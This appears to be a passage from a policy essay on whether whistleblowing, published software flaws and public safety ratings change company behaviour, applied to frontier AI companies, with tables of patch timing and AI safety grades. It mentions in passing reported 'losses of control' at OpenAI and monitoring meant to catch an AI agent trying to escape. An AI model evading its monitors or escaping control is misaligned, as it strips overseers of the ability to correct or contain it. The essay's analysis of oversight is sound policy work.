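A leak can also frighten the people who benefit from misconduct. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) studied leaks of customer data from banks in tax havens. After the first leak, customers suddenly withdrew deposits, and banks known to help with tax evasion lost market value. Later leaks had similar but smaller effects.

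### How publishing a software flaw affects its repair

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, 2010) studied how long software companies took to fix flaws, mostly in the early 2000s. They estimated that once a flaw was public, a company that had not yet fixed it became about two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day.

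Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance of releasing the patch each day while the flaw is private. The average wait is then 100 days (1 divided by 0.01). Publication raises the daily chance to 2.5 per cent, which cuts the average wait to 40 days. If the researcher publishes after 90 days, as Google's Project Zero normally does, the flaw has about a 40 per cent chance of still being unfixed (0.99 to the power of 90). In that case, the patch takes another 40 days on average.

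| When the researcher publishes | Average wait for a patch | Average time the flaw is public but unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 40 days | 40 days |
| After 90 days | 76 days | 16 days |
| Never | 100 days | None |

In this example, the 90-day deadline replaces 40 days of private exposure with 16 days of public exposure. That trade is worthwhile only if a day of public exposure does less than 2.5 times as much harm as a day of private exposure. For a flaw that criminals could exploit immediately, a day of public exposure probably does much more harm than that. The best argument for a deadline is therefore that a company expecting publication on day 90 has a reason to finish before then, which this calculation leaves out.

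The estimate also depends on comparing similar flaws. The Shape of Code (2016), a software engineering blog, plotted data that Arora and colleagues had released and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. But a simple plot can mislead. If researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies fix those first, private reports will appear to get faster repairs even if publicity helps. The statistical model in the 2010 paper adjusts for severity, but it can't adjust for every difference between published and privately reported flaws.

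### How far this carries over to AI companies

Of the findings from other industries, the one that applies best to frontier AI companies is that employees are well placed to notice misconduct. Dyck and colleagues estimated that people with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud than those without it. Outsiders can at least read a company's accounts, but almost nobody outside OpenAI could have known how it monitored its tests.

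Rewards are much less suited to AI security, because a weak safeguard usually leaves no stolen money to recover and share. A law could instead give the whistleblower part of a fine, but the sums might be too small. OpenAI might be fined $400,000 for its 80 reported losses of control. If California won only that amount, a 30 per cent share would be $120,000. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity just by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers. Neither SB 53 nor the federal whistleblower bill offers a reward of this kind.

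Wilde's result depends on managers fearing scrutiny from a regulator that knows what to look for. Financial regulators have legal definitions of misreporting and decades of practice in finding it. An OSHA inspector can check a machine for a missing guard in an afternoon. Few officials could judge whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI agent trying to escape, so an AI executive has less reason to fear a tip. Regulators could hire people with that expertise or bring in assessors like METR.

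It would also be hard to repeat Wilde's study for AI. If a company with weak safeguards had a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident each year, and one with strong safeguards had a 0.5 per cent chance, about 90 per cent of the weak companies and 98 per cent of the strong ones would have no incident in five years. With only five or six leading companies to study, researchers could not tell the two groups apart by their incident records. They would have to measure the safeguards directly, which would require access to the companies.

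Internal reporting probably helps AI companies too, but the evidence concerns different kinds of problems. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) gives theft, harassment and financial manipulation as examples. Managers mostly agree that these are wrong, so once they believe a report, they know roughly what to do. The two OpenAI employees who emailed about monitoring had the harder task of persuading executives that a risk was worth a delay.

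The research on software repairs applies directly to ordinary software flaws, such as the one in OpenAI's community forum, but less well to criticism of a policy. A company rushes to fix a published flaw because attackers can exploit it the same day and anyone can check whether the fix works. When Oliver Habryka argued publicly that cloud companies could take Anthropic's model weights, ordinary criminals could not act on his argument. There was also no agreed way to test a fix, and Anthropic could respond by changing what it had promised instead of improving its security.

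### Have published ratings changed AI companies?

AI companies have also been the subject of repeated publicity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, was the fourth edition of a report card in which independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. The first edition's results appear in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

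| Company | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |

The leading companies and Meta have better grades than in 2024, but between the last two editions one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. Bad publicity had no consistent effect. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst grades in December 2025. Seven months later, Meta's grade had improved slightly and the other two had failing grades.

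Small changes in grade mean little, because the 2026 edition added two measures, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. Reviewers also decide for themselves how much each measure counts. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 below a C+, but one sentence of the report calls it a C+.

The Future of Life Institute says its grades can't show whether companies protect their model weights better, because companies rarely disclose what they invest in that protection. It can compare their published commitments, and the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

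Whistleblowing policies are easier to track because a company has either published one or it hasn't. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of seven graded companies that had. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of nine, though Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details. The ratings may have encouraged Anthropic to publish, but other pressures may have too. The campaign post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* had asked companies to do so, and since January 2026 SB 53 has required large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel.

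The published policies offer several ways to report a concern and some protection against retaliation, but even the best scored at or near zero on how the company investigates reports and checks that the system works. Reviewers thought that the conduct of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The clearest example was Meta, which was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The evidence for these judgments runs only to 3 June 2026, about four months before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.
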